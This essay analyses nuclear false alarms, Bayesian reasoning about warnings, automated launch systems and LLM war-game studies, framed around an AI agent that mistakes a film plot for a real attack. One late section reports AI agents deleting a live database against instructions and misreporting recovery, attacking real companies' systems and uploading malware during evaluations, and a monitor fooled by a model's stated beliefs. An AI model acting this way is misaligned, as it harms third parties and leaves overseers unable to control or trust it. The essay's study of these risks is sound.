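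Confirming an attack takes time. In the sequence Hart and Goldwater describe, coastal radars detect missiles from submarines within minutes of launch, and the northern radars detect long-range missiles several minutes after that. A state that wants to fire before the first warheads land has to get the second reading in the time left. China is now building a system to let it fire that early, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that it will face the same risks of false signals, malfunctions and misread data that the Americans and Soviets faced.

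### The base-rate calculation

How much a report should change anyone's mind depends partly on the probability of an attack before the report arrived, which statisticians call the prior, or base rate. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Assume that at any given moment there is a 1 in 10 million chance that missiles are on their way. If an attack lasts half an hour, that means about one attack every 570 years. Assume also that a web search returns a page that seems to report an attack 90% of the time when missiles are on their way and 5% of the time when they aren't.

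Now imagine that the agent runs its search at 10 million separate moments.

- At one of them an attack is under way, and the search finds a report of it with probability 0.9.
- At the other 9,999,999 there is no attack, but 5% of the searches return something that looks like a report. That makes about 500,000 false reports.

The probability that any one of these reports is true is 0.9 / 500,000.9, or about 2 in a million. The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is easiest to write with odds:

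odds after the report = odds before × P(report | attack) / P(report | no attack)

The fraction here is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so the search result makes an attack 18 times more likely. But an attack was so unlikely to begin with that it is still very unlikely.

Even 5% is too low once a well-known film about a missile and Chicago exists. The operator's four words will bring up its plot nearly every time, whether or not there is an attack. The fraction is then close to 1, and the probability of an attack stays at about 1 in 10 million.

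The same calculation works for sensors. Suppose each of two sensors detects 90% of real attacks and raises a false alarm at 1 in 10,000 moments when there is no attack. If the sensors are independent, both detect a real attack 81% of the time, and both raise a false alarm at 1 in 100 million moments. With an average of one real attack per 10 million moments, that period would have an average of 0.81 true double alarms and 0.1 false ones. The probability that a double alarm is true is therefore 0.81 / 0.91, or about 89%. For an alarm from a single sensor, the probability would be below 0.1%.

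These imaginary sensors are better than the ones the United States had in 1980. At the assumed rate, one of them would raise two or three false alarms in 18 months. Between January 1979 and June 1980, by Hart and Goldwater's count, officers held 147 conferences to assess detections that might have threatened North America, and another 3,703 for routine matters. They went on to the next level, a threat assessment conference, four times, and never held a missile attack conference, which brings in the president.

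### Crises and shared faults

The probability of a real attack depends heavily on the prior, which rises in a crisis, and on the assumption that the sensors are independent. The next table, also illustrative, shows that probability if the prior rises to 1 in 1,000, and if one in ten of each sensor's false alarms comes from a fault that triggers both.

| What the officer has | Calm (prior 1 in 10 million) | Crisis (prior 1 in 1,000) |
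|---|---|---|
| A web result | 0.0002% | 1.8% |
| One sensor alarm | 0.09% | 90% |
| Two alarms, independent sensors | 89% | 99.999% |
| Two alarms, sensors with a shared fault | 0.8% | 99% |

In a crisis, an alarm from one sensor is about as convincing as alarms from two in calm times. An officer would be right to take it seriously, but a false alarm from that sensor would look the same. The web result remains weak evidence, and the 1.8% figure is probably too high because people talk about missiles much more online during a crisis, which makes false reports more common. If half of all searches returned a false report, the figure would fall to about 0.2%.

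The political scientist Scott Sagan has made a similar point about the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officials might have launched bombers "or worse" if relations with Moscow had been more tense or if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time. A false alarm can also give the other side a real signal to react to. In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and do the same with their own. An official replied that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

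In the last row of the table, the sensors share a fault, so their false alarms are no longer independent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It raises the rate of false double alarms from 1 in 100 million moments to 1 in 100,000, and in calm times the probability that a double alarm means a real attack drops from 89% to less than 1%. A computer that processes data from both sensors could easily cause such a failure.

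Web pages are especially unlikely to be independent sources. An agent told to find a second source for the missile over Chicago would find dozens of pages, all based on the same film. Those pages would probably make it clear that the missile came from a film, but copies of a hoax wouldn't be as easy to recognize.

### When test data looks like an attack

In the worst American false alarm, on 9 November 1979, a display at NORAD's headquarters showed more than 200 missiles on their way from Soviet submarines. Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memo, forwarded to President Carter Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation that a test attack scenario had got into the live warning display and the system had automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The crew could not tell from the display that the attack was false.

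Sensor data showed that the warning was false. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received some of this data directly as well as through NORAD's computers. Within a minute they noticed discrepancies. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. Officials ruled the warning false in under six minutes, although ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

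Accounts of this incident differ. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual version, in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls that a distortion, because NORAD was using the attack software to test its computers when the data moved to the live display for reasons nobody could explain. After four months investigating, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person or a computer had caused it. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had an interest in sounding reassuring, but he was writing privately to the president less than two weeks after the event.

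Whatever the cause, the error was about where the data came from. The simulation was accurate as a simulation, but the information identifying it as one was lost somewhere between the test and the display. The Chicago plot summary similarly loses the word "film".

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes similar errors on two consecutive days in March 1980, despite new precautions. On 5 March, a computer at a radar site that was not yet in service matched a simulated target to a real one. On 6 March, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data as real data. Staff recognised both errors quickly, largely because they knew tests were going on and a general was monitoring them.

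A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same layout as an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

Early on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles, then 200. Crews went to their bombers and started the engines. SAC had them do this even when it knew the data was ambiguous. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, details the sequence. Twelve minutes after SAC's first false reading, the Pentagon's display also began to show 200 missiles. Shortly afterwards it showed 220 long-range missiles that had supposedly already landed.

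According to Hart and Goldwater, three signs revealed the error: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles. Engineers then changed a program to catch the error if it happened again, but the program missed it when it returned on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

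A hardware fault in the chip produced an attack report because of how the message was laid out. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that NORAD replaced the blank attack reports with ordinary communications test messages. It also added a display showing its staff what they were sending to others, and moved software testing to a separate site at a cost of $16 million. These changes made it harder to mistake a test for a warning, but did not improve the satellites or radars.

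Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war, because people at every step had judged the data correctly. GAO, however, told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because starting a bomber's engines is a premature reaction but still far from a launch. GAO also found that false events continued after the repairs.

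Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause anyone to ignore a real one. A search agent that produced dozens of wrong answers a day would create the same problem, because its users would either react to too many of them or learn to dismiss them all.

People can also mistake a drill for a real attack when it is labelled as a drill. On 13 January 2018, staff at Hawaii's emergency management agency heard a recorded drill message that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but included the words "this is not a drill" in the middle. One employee missed the beginning, believed the rest, and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The US military had detected no launch and confirmed this to state officials within minutes. But the agency had no correction ready to send, and it took 38 minutes for one to reach people's phones.

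### When the sensors are wrong, or the rocket is real

Sensors caused some alarms directly. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a missile launch and its point of impact. GAO thought errors of this kind could happen again, because nobody can design a system for every exception.

The best-known sensor error happened in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. Satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

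Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, gives two reasons for Petrov's doubts. An American attack with only five missiles seemed unlikely, and Petrov knew the warning system was new and largely untested. Other accounts also cite the lack of radar confirmation. Petrov's explanations varied between interviews, so it is hard to know which reason mattered most at the time.

The first reason can be included in the base-rate calculation. Suppose that only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while false alarms usually show just a few. An alarm that shows five then has about a hundredth of the weight it would otherwise have as evidence of an attack. The Chicago plot summary describes a single missile, so Petrov's reasoning would count even more heavily against it. A rule that checks only whether an attack is "confirmed" would ignore the number of missiles.

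It is less clear that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a hostile Russian account, quotes retired general Vasily Lata as saying that the satellites were still being tested and were not yet part of the weapons control system. Petrov's job was to report alarms to a higher centre, which would check them against other sensors before anything reached the leadership. Soviet plans also relied mainly on retaliating after warheads had landed. Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but a later check would probably have exposed the false alarm if he hadn't.

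Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says it is "anyone's guess" whether an AI system would have shared Stanislav Petrov's doubts. A machine trained on the doctrine of the time might have classified five missiles as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership, and another human officer might have done the same. The alarm also came only weeks after Soviet pilots shot down a Korean airliner, when an attack would have seemed more plausible than usual.

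In January 1995, a Russian radar correctly detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was switched on for the first time in an emergency. The rocket was a Black Brant XII on a scientific flight to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. After several minutes of tracking, they could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

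Petrov's argument from the number of missiles would have been less reassuring here. In slides on the incident, Postol (2022) explains why a single missile could have looked like the start of a larger attack. X-rays from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere would ionise the air at 60 to 80 km. The ionised air would absorb radar signals, blinding the radars Russia needed to detect the missiles that followed.

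A second kind of sensor would not have settled the matter either, since a research rocket has a hot motor and also reflects radio waves. The crews needed to know whose rocket it was and what it was for, which they would have learned from Norway's message. The case is therefore closer to the errors of provenance than to Petrov's false alarm. The Americans faced a milder case on 15 March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise and one seemed, from its early track, as if it could hit the United States.

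### The minister and the fake story

The case most like the Chicago query involved no sensors. In December 2016 a website published an invented story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, believed it and replied on Twitter that Israel had forgotten Pakistan was "a Nuclear state too".

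The story attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left office seven months earlier. A quick search would have revealed the mistake. The Israeli defence ministry publicly called the report fictitious, and the exchange ended there. Neither country is known to have moved any forces.

People make the same error as the software in the scenario. Asif was a senior official of a nuclear-armed state with a staff who could have checked the story, yet he responded to a fabricated web page with a reminder of his country's arsenal. The main difference is that he made his mistake in a public message, which the other side could read and correct, whereas the software's mistake produces a database entry that nobody outside the command centre can see.

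### Whether open sources would help

There is still a reasonable case for letting a warning system make some use of the open internet, because preparations for nuclear war are hard to hide and public information can give grounds for doubting an alarm. When Russia fired a new ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, observers did not fear a nuclear attack, according to the analyst William Alberque in The Star's *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024). They had seen no sign that Russia was moving warheads or preparing other forces, and Alberque expected "a huge signature" before any nuclear use.

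Suppose, as another illustration, that 80% of real attacks follow visible preparations, and that similar activity is visible at 10% of other times. If analysts look and find no such activity, the 89% probability of an attack after two sensor alarms falls to about 64%. That reduction is useful, but it doesn't rule out an attack. The reduction would be smaller for an attack from submarines already at sea, which need fewer visible preparations.

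AI could help with this work. Agahi suggests using it to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and to look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to faulty equipment. That might have helped in 1983, but it would have helped less in November 1979, because the test data was designed to resemble an attack. Agahi also doubts that AI systems have the political and military context to judge whether a launch is a threat, and Messmer adds that there is very little data from real nuclear crises to train them on.

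The opposing view is that open sources mostly add noise, and that an enemy can deliberately add more. Reversemode (2025), a security research site, describes a disinformation campaign that supported a false nuclear scare with a real-time public radiation map run by a maker of personal radiation detectors. Posts about the scare had millions of views, and some news outlets published stories based on them. A radiation map looks much more like a sensor than a film synopsis does, and a program that gathers "independent" readings from the web might well include it.

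Another weakness is that the public would have little to report for most of a missile's half-hour flight from Russia. Open sources are much more useful for exposing a published false statement, such as the threat attributed to Ya'alon or the missile in the Chicago plot, than for checking a five-minute-old sensor alarm.

The two views are easier to reconcile if public information can count against an alarm but never in favour of one. Under that rule, the film synopsis could not trigger a launch, but a second search that turned up the film's cast could still help prevent one. An enemy could exploit the rule by planting false reassurance during a real attack. That might delay a response, but the submarines at sea could still retaliate.

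## What would let a machine launch on its own

The database entry "attack on the homeland: confirmed" can lead to a launch only if other software reads it and is able to order or prepare a launch. How close a false entry can come to causing a launch therefore depends on the role the system's designers gave the computer.

### Four roles for a computer

| Role | What the computer does | What it would do in the Chicago query |
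|---|---|---|
| Informing | Collects and presents information | Shows an officer a report of a missile heading for Chicago |
| Recommending | Proposes a course of action | Suggests retaliating and ranks the available strikes |
| Preparing | Readies a launch that a person must release | Alerts the crews, selects a war plan and drafts the order |
| Releasing | Sends a valid order without anyone's approval | Sends it |

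The Chicago query leads to a launch only if the computer has the releasing role, or if it has the preparing role and a person's approval has become a formality. For example, an officer might have ten seconds to approve an order already on the screen, with no time to look at the evidence behind it. If the launch goes ahead unless somebody cancels it, the computer has the releasing role, even if its designers call it something else.

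A computer could trigger a launch without controlling the missiles, because the crews would carry out any order that came with valid codes. This doesn't require AI, since the standing rule in the Chicago query could be one line of ordinary code that sends the order if the entry reads "confirmed". A language model makes that rule more dangerous because it can fill in the entry from a web page.

### Why a state might automate retaliation

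Countries adopt launch on warning because they fear that a first strike could leave them unable to retaliate. That fear is also the main reason to automate retaliation. An enemy would gain little by killing a country's leaders if retaliation didn't depend on them.

Schwartz and Horowitz review the arguments for and against automating nuclear launch in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Supporters of automation point to hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones, all of which could leave leaders less time to respond. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States needs such a system. The motive to automate should be strongest in a state with few weapons that would survive an attack. A state with submarines hidden at sea can wait before responding, and it can arrange in advance for human officers to take over if its leaders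 die.

Very few scholars want to automate the launch itself, and even those fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear systems see substantial risk in removing people from the decision. One reason is that automated systems can do damage very quickly. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike could not be undone. Another reason is that software can work as designed but act on bad data. Schwartz and Horowitz cite MCAS, the flight software behind fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. It repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Hackers could also try to trigger an automated system, or to disable it before an attack.

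### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

No other state is known to have come as close as the Soviet Union to letting a machine launch nuclear weapons on its own. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, entered service in 1985, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a less automatic system than popular accounts do, which often say it would have destroyed the United States with nobody left alive to give the order. Podvig warns, though, that the evidence is mostly memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

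In Podvig's account, Soviet retaliation worked in stages:

1. In peacetime, the command equipment was physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. If the early-warning system reported an attack, a duty officer set up a conference call that probably included the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they sent a "preliminary command" from their nuclear briefcases. This opened the channels for a launch order but did not give one.
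3. The General Staff then waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
4. The leaders decided whether to retaliate. They could choose not to.
5. If the leaders and the main command post were gone, a reserve command post could give the order, because the preliminary command had authorised it to do so.

Perimeter was one way of sending that order. It used command missiles, which would fly over the country and transmit the launch command to the silos, bypassing every level of command in between. Beudot writes that the silos would have opened even if their crews were dead. The Soviet Union had therefore automated the last part of the launch, from the order to the missile, but people still decided whether to send the order.

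According to Beudot, Perimeter's bunker had three duty officers. Schwartz and Horowitz mention one official, who would receive launch authority after the system had detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the leadership. The system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors, and Beudot also lists light sensors. Nobody outside Russia knows how much freedom the officers had to refuse. Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss a fully automatic mode, which the leadership would switch on during a "threatening period" after warning the enemy. According to Podvig, the idea did not win enough support among the leaders, and the system never operated that way.

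The Chicago plot summary would not have met Perimeter's conditions. The missile in the summary has not landed, so no sensor could have detected an explosion, and the leaders could still have been reached by telephone. Podvig adds that Soviet leaders might have held back even after a single real detonation, assuming it was an accident.

Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* treats a false indication of attack from Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, as one of three main routes to an accidental US-Russian nuclear war, along with a false early warning and a conventional war that gets out of hand. Some natural events resemble a nuclear explosion to several sensors at once. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk in 2013 produced a flash, a shock wave and a seismic signal, though no nuclear radiation. During a false alarm, leaders might also have sent the preliminary command in good faith,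 removing the peacetime protection and leaving the reserve post dependent on its sensors, telephone lines and officers. Podvig thinks the threshold for issuing that command was "not prohibitively high" because it was not a launch order.

Perimeter may still be active in some form. Podvig expects that Russia's basic procedures have changed little, although since 2020 its published doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data that missiles are on their way.

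### Automated threats

A state might also automate its weapons to get its way in a dispute. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated launch system commits a state in a similar way, because the harm of nuclear war doesn't affect a computer's decision unless someone programs it to.

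They tested this with surveys in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, people decide whether to launch. In the other, Putin announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO's missiles or aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

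| Respondents | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make people readier to back down? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes. 20% strongly opposed defying Putin, against 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | Not by a statistically significant amount |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No. Both versions averaged about 39% | Yes. Support for defying him was about 9 points lower |

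The second survey dropped a sentence saying that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, so some of the first result may have come from that wording. Oddly, the politicians thought nuclear use was equally likely with or without a machine in charge, but they were less willing to risk it with one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters.

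In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a shorter article on the same research, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) say that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The results were less clear-cut than that. The surveys also leave out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is proving that the system exists and is switched on. They do show why a government might be tempted to automate its threats, which the two researchers present as a danger to prepare for, not a policy to copy.

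A system built for coercion would also be easier to set off by accident than Perimeter. A system meant to avenge a destroyed government can wait for nuclear explosions, but one meant to stop NATO from helping Estonia has to react to aircraft and conventional missiles, which armed forces move around all the time. Its designers would need to know what those forces were doing and why, and some of that information comes from intelligence reports and the news, which are wrong much more often than readings of nuclear explosions.

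### Would any leader hand over the decision?

There are good reasons to think that no leader would let a machine launch nuclear weapons on its own. Heads of government have spent decades keeping these weapons under their personal control, and an automatic system would take away their power to stop a war that could kill them. The Soviet leadership considered and rejected full automation at a time when it feared an American first strike. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

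The weapons are also not on the internet. Before a film synopsis from a search engine could reach a missile silo, engineers would have to connect the two, get the connection through security reviews and supply the software with valid codes. Many people would have a chance to notice the danger. The literal version of the Chicago query, with a search box wired to the missiles, is therefore very unlikely in any state whose launch arrangements outsiders know much about.

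But this argument assumes that handing over the decision would be a single, recognisable act. It could also happen through a series of changes that each look reasonable:

- An intelligence office lets an agent write the overnight summary of threats.
- A contractor adds a status field, so that other programs can read the summary's conclusion.
- Planners let their software use the field to pick a matching war plan and draft the order, which saves several minutes.
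- After officers respond too slowly in an exercise, commanders cut the approval step to one key press.

None of these changes gives a machine the authority to launch. Network barriers would not necessarily block the search error, because analysts bring outside information into secure systems as part of their work, and can do so by typing it in or using one-way links built for the purpose. A false statement could eventually reach an officer as a finished order.

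Militaries have prepared to retaliate before confirming an attack. In June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines because of data that their headquarters knew was ambiguous. Soviet leaders could also issue their preliminary command, a preparatory step, before they were sure of an attack. Such steps are useful if the attack is real, but after a false alarm they leave fewer steps between the mistake and a launch, and the other side may see them and start preparing too.

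The first two changes on the list resemble what armed forces already do with AI outside nuclear command. There is no public evidence of the last two in any nuclear force. A launch at the end of this path would still need someone to press the key. The protection that person provides depends on how much people come to rely on the machine's advice.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have mainly used war games to test what language models would recommend if they advised on nuclear decisions. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries and found that most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but later researchers have built on the method.

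In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

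At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved even a minimal concession. Their mildest action was to return to the starting position. The next table covers each model's 14 appearances, including both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached a strategic nuclear threat or beyond | Reached full-scale nuclear war |
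|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, both by accident |

The accidents came from the rules of the game. Whenever a side took a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Payne meant this to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action or technical failure. At least one accident happened in 86% of games, which is about what one would expect. If the chance is 10% each time, 20 nuclear-level actions will produce at least one accident 88% of the time.

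Critics object that this rule inflated the results, and they are right about the most extreme outcome. Two of the three full-scale wars began when the program raised GPT-5.2's choice to the maximum. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and, in the other, a campaign of tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Both games then ended, so the model had no chance to explain or pull back. Payne discloses all this, but still counts the two wars in GPT-5.2's totals and at one point describes the model as willing to go that far. The game also left out accidents that make an action weaker, such as an order failing to arrive, which can happen in reality.

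The scoring also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model playing to win would escalate. The scoring doesn't fully explain the results, since the three models behaved very differently under the same rules, but it makes the 95% figure a poor guide to what they would advise a real government.

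Payne's finding about deadlines is more relevant to the Chicago query, because the false report would include a missile's impact time, which is also a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

Jensen and colleagues tested more models and removed the incentive to win. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences to raise the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force,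 and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

The models looked far more cautious here. None chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They threatened nuclear use more often. The combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. On average, the models picked a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies.

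The same model often gave different answers to the same question. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this on 42% of prompts, so an officer who asked it the same question twice could get a nuclear threat one time and something milder the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

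Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. It made no significant difference to the other five. A false entry saying that the homeland was under attack would give a model similar information, though no one has tested that directly.

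This benchmark's multiple-choice questions leave out most of what an adviser can do, such as asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models picked it 19% of the time. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, so the results cannot show whether a diplomat or a general would have been more careful.

These studies tested models that recommend actions, so they provide very little evidence about a computer that can launch weapons itself. Each model was told what had happened and had to choose a response, whereas the mistake in the Chicago query comes earlier, when the software decides what has happened. None of the models had to check whether an attack was real, and none was connected to anything resembling a launch system. The standing rule in the Chicago query doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so even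 the most restrained model in the benchmark would make no difference once the entry reads "confirmed".

### Agents that acted on false beliefs

Ordinary computing provides evidence about agents that misjudge their situation and then act. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database after he told it to change nothing. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but he found that he could. It also wrote that it had panicked on seeing what looked like an empty database. Such explanations are weak evidence of the cause, since a model writes them afterwards in the same way as any other text.

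The best-documented cases are from 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company's Claude models had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online, and they broke into real systems.

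One of the errors closely resembles the confusion over "Chicago". The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It obtained passwords, reached a database of real customer or business records and deleted some of them. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise because the name matched and the site was reachable.

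Claude Mythos 5 went further and created an account on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software, then uploaded a malicious package. Over about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database. Early on, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year.

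In July Anthropic blamed the incidents on a false belief, saying the models had been told they were in a simulation and acted accordingly. In September it withdrew much of that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also disclosed a fourth case. The company said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

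The change is based partly on experiments in which researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown individual results from the incident, without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. A third model had originally stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

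The circumstances were unusual. The models were instructed to attack something, people had given them false information, and the usual safeguards were off. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, where Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

These models mistook real systems for fictional ones, the reverse of the Chicago query, where the command system treats fiction as real. In both cases the software misjudges what kind of information it has, as the crew did in 1979 when NORAD's test data appeared on the live display. The experiments with Mythos 5 suggest that such a mistake may be harder to correct than to prevent. An agent that had already recorded an attack might find the film's cast list and explain it away.

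A second AI might not catch the error. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's statements that the systems were simulated. A monitor in a command centre could make the same mistake if it read the agent's account of an attack on Chicago without checking the satellite data.

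## What counts as human confirmation

An officer who reads only the agent's account of the attack on Chicago can be fooled just as a monitoring program can. Armed forces usually promise to prevent this by keeping a human "in the loop". People use that phrase for several arrangements, and under some of them the Chicago query would still end in a launch.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until they approve, and on the loop if it acts by itself unless they stop it. The Patriot, an air-defence missile system the US Army has had since 1984, can work either way. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the computer fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley is an engineering psychologist whose work on the Patriot goes back more than 35 years.

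| What the officer does | In the loop | On the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Launch | Launch |
| Objects | No launch | No launch |
| Nothing | No launch | Launch |

Having an officer in the loop differs from having one on the loop only when he does nothing, for example because he is out of the room, is still reading, or has lost the line to his desk. After the Chicago query, silence from an officer on the loop would start a nuclear war, while with an officer in the loop it would leave a false entry in a log. In a real attack, silence from an officer in the loop would prevent retaliation, which is why some planners prefer to have him on the loop.

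### What makes a check real

Suppose the command system requires an officer to approve a launch. His screen shows the words "attack confirmed, source verified" above a button marked "approve". The software wrote "verified" because the web page came from a well-known site and opened without errors.

The officer would see the same message whether the missile was real or fictional, so he would approve equally often in both cases. By Bayes' theorem, his approval therefore doesn't change the odds of an attack. He has confirmed only that the message reached him. If the screen also showed the page's title, *A House of Dynamite*, followed by the word "film", he would stop the launch within seconds.

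The officer's title helps only if he has information from outside the system, enough time, the competence to judge, the power to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. If any one of these conditions isn't met, the launch could go ahead.

Without outside information, the officer can only compare the agent's work with itself. If he asks for details, the agent gives him a longer summary of the same plot. He needs a satellite display, a radar operator on the telephone, or at least the original page. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists did better on average when given contextual information, but not when given an AI's predictions. The radiologists also treated the predictions as statistically independent of what they already knew. An officer who had read the agent's overnight summary could make a similar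 mistake when its alert arrived, and count one web page as two sources.

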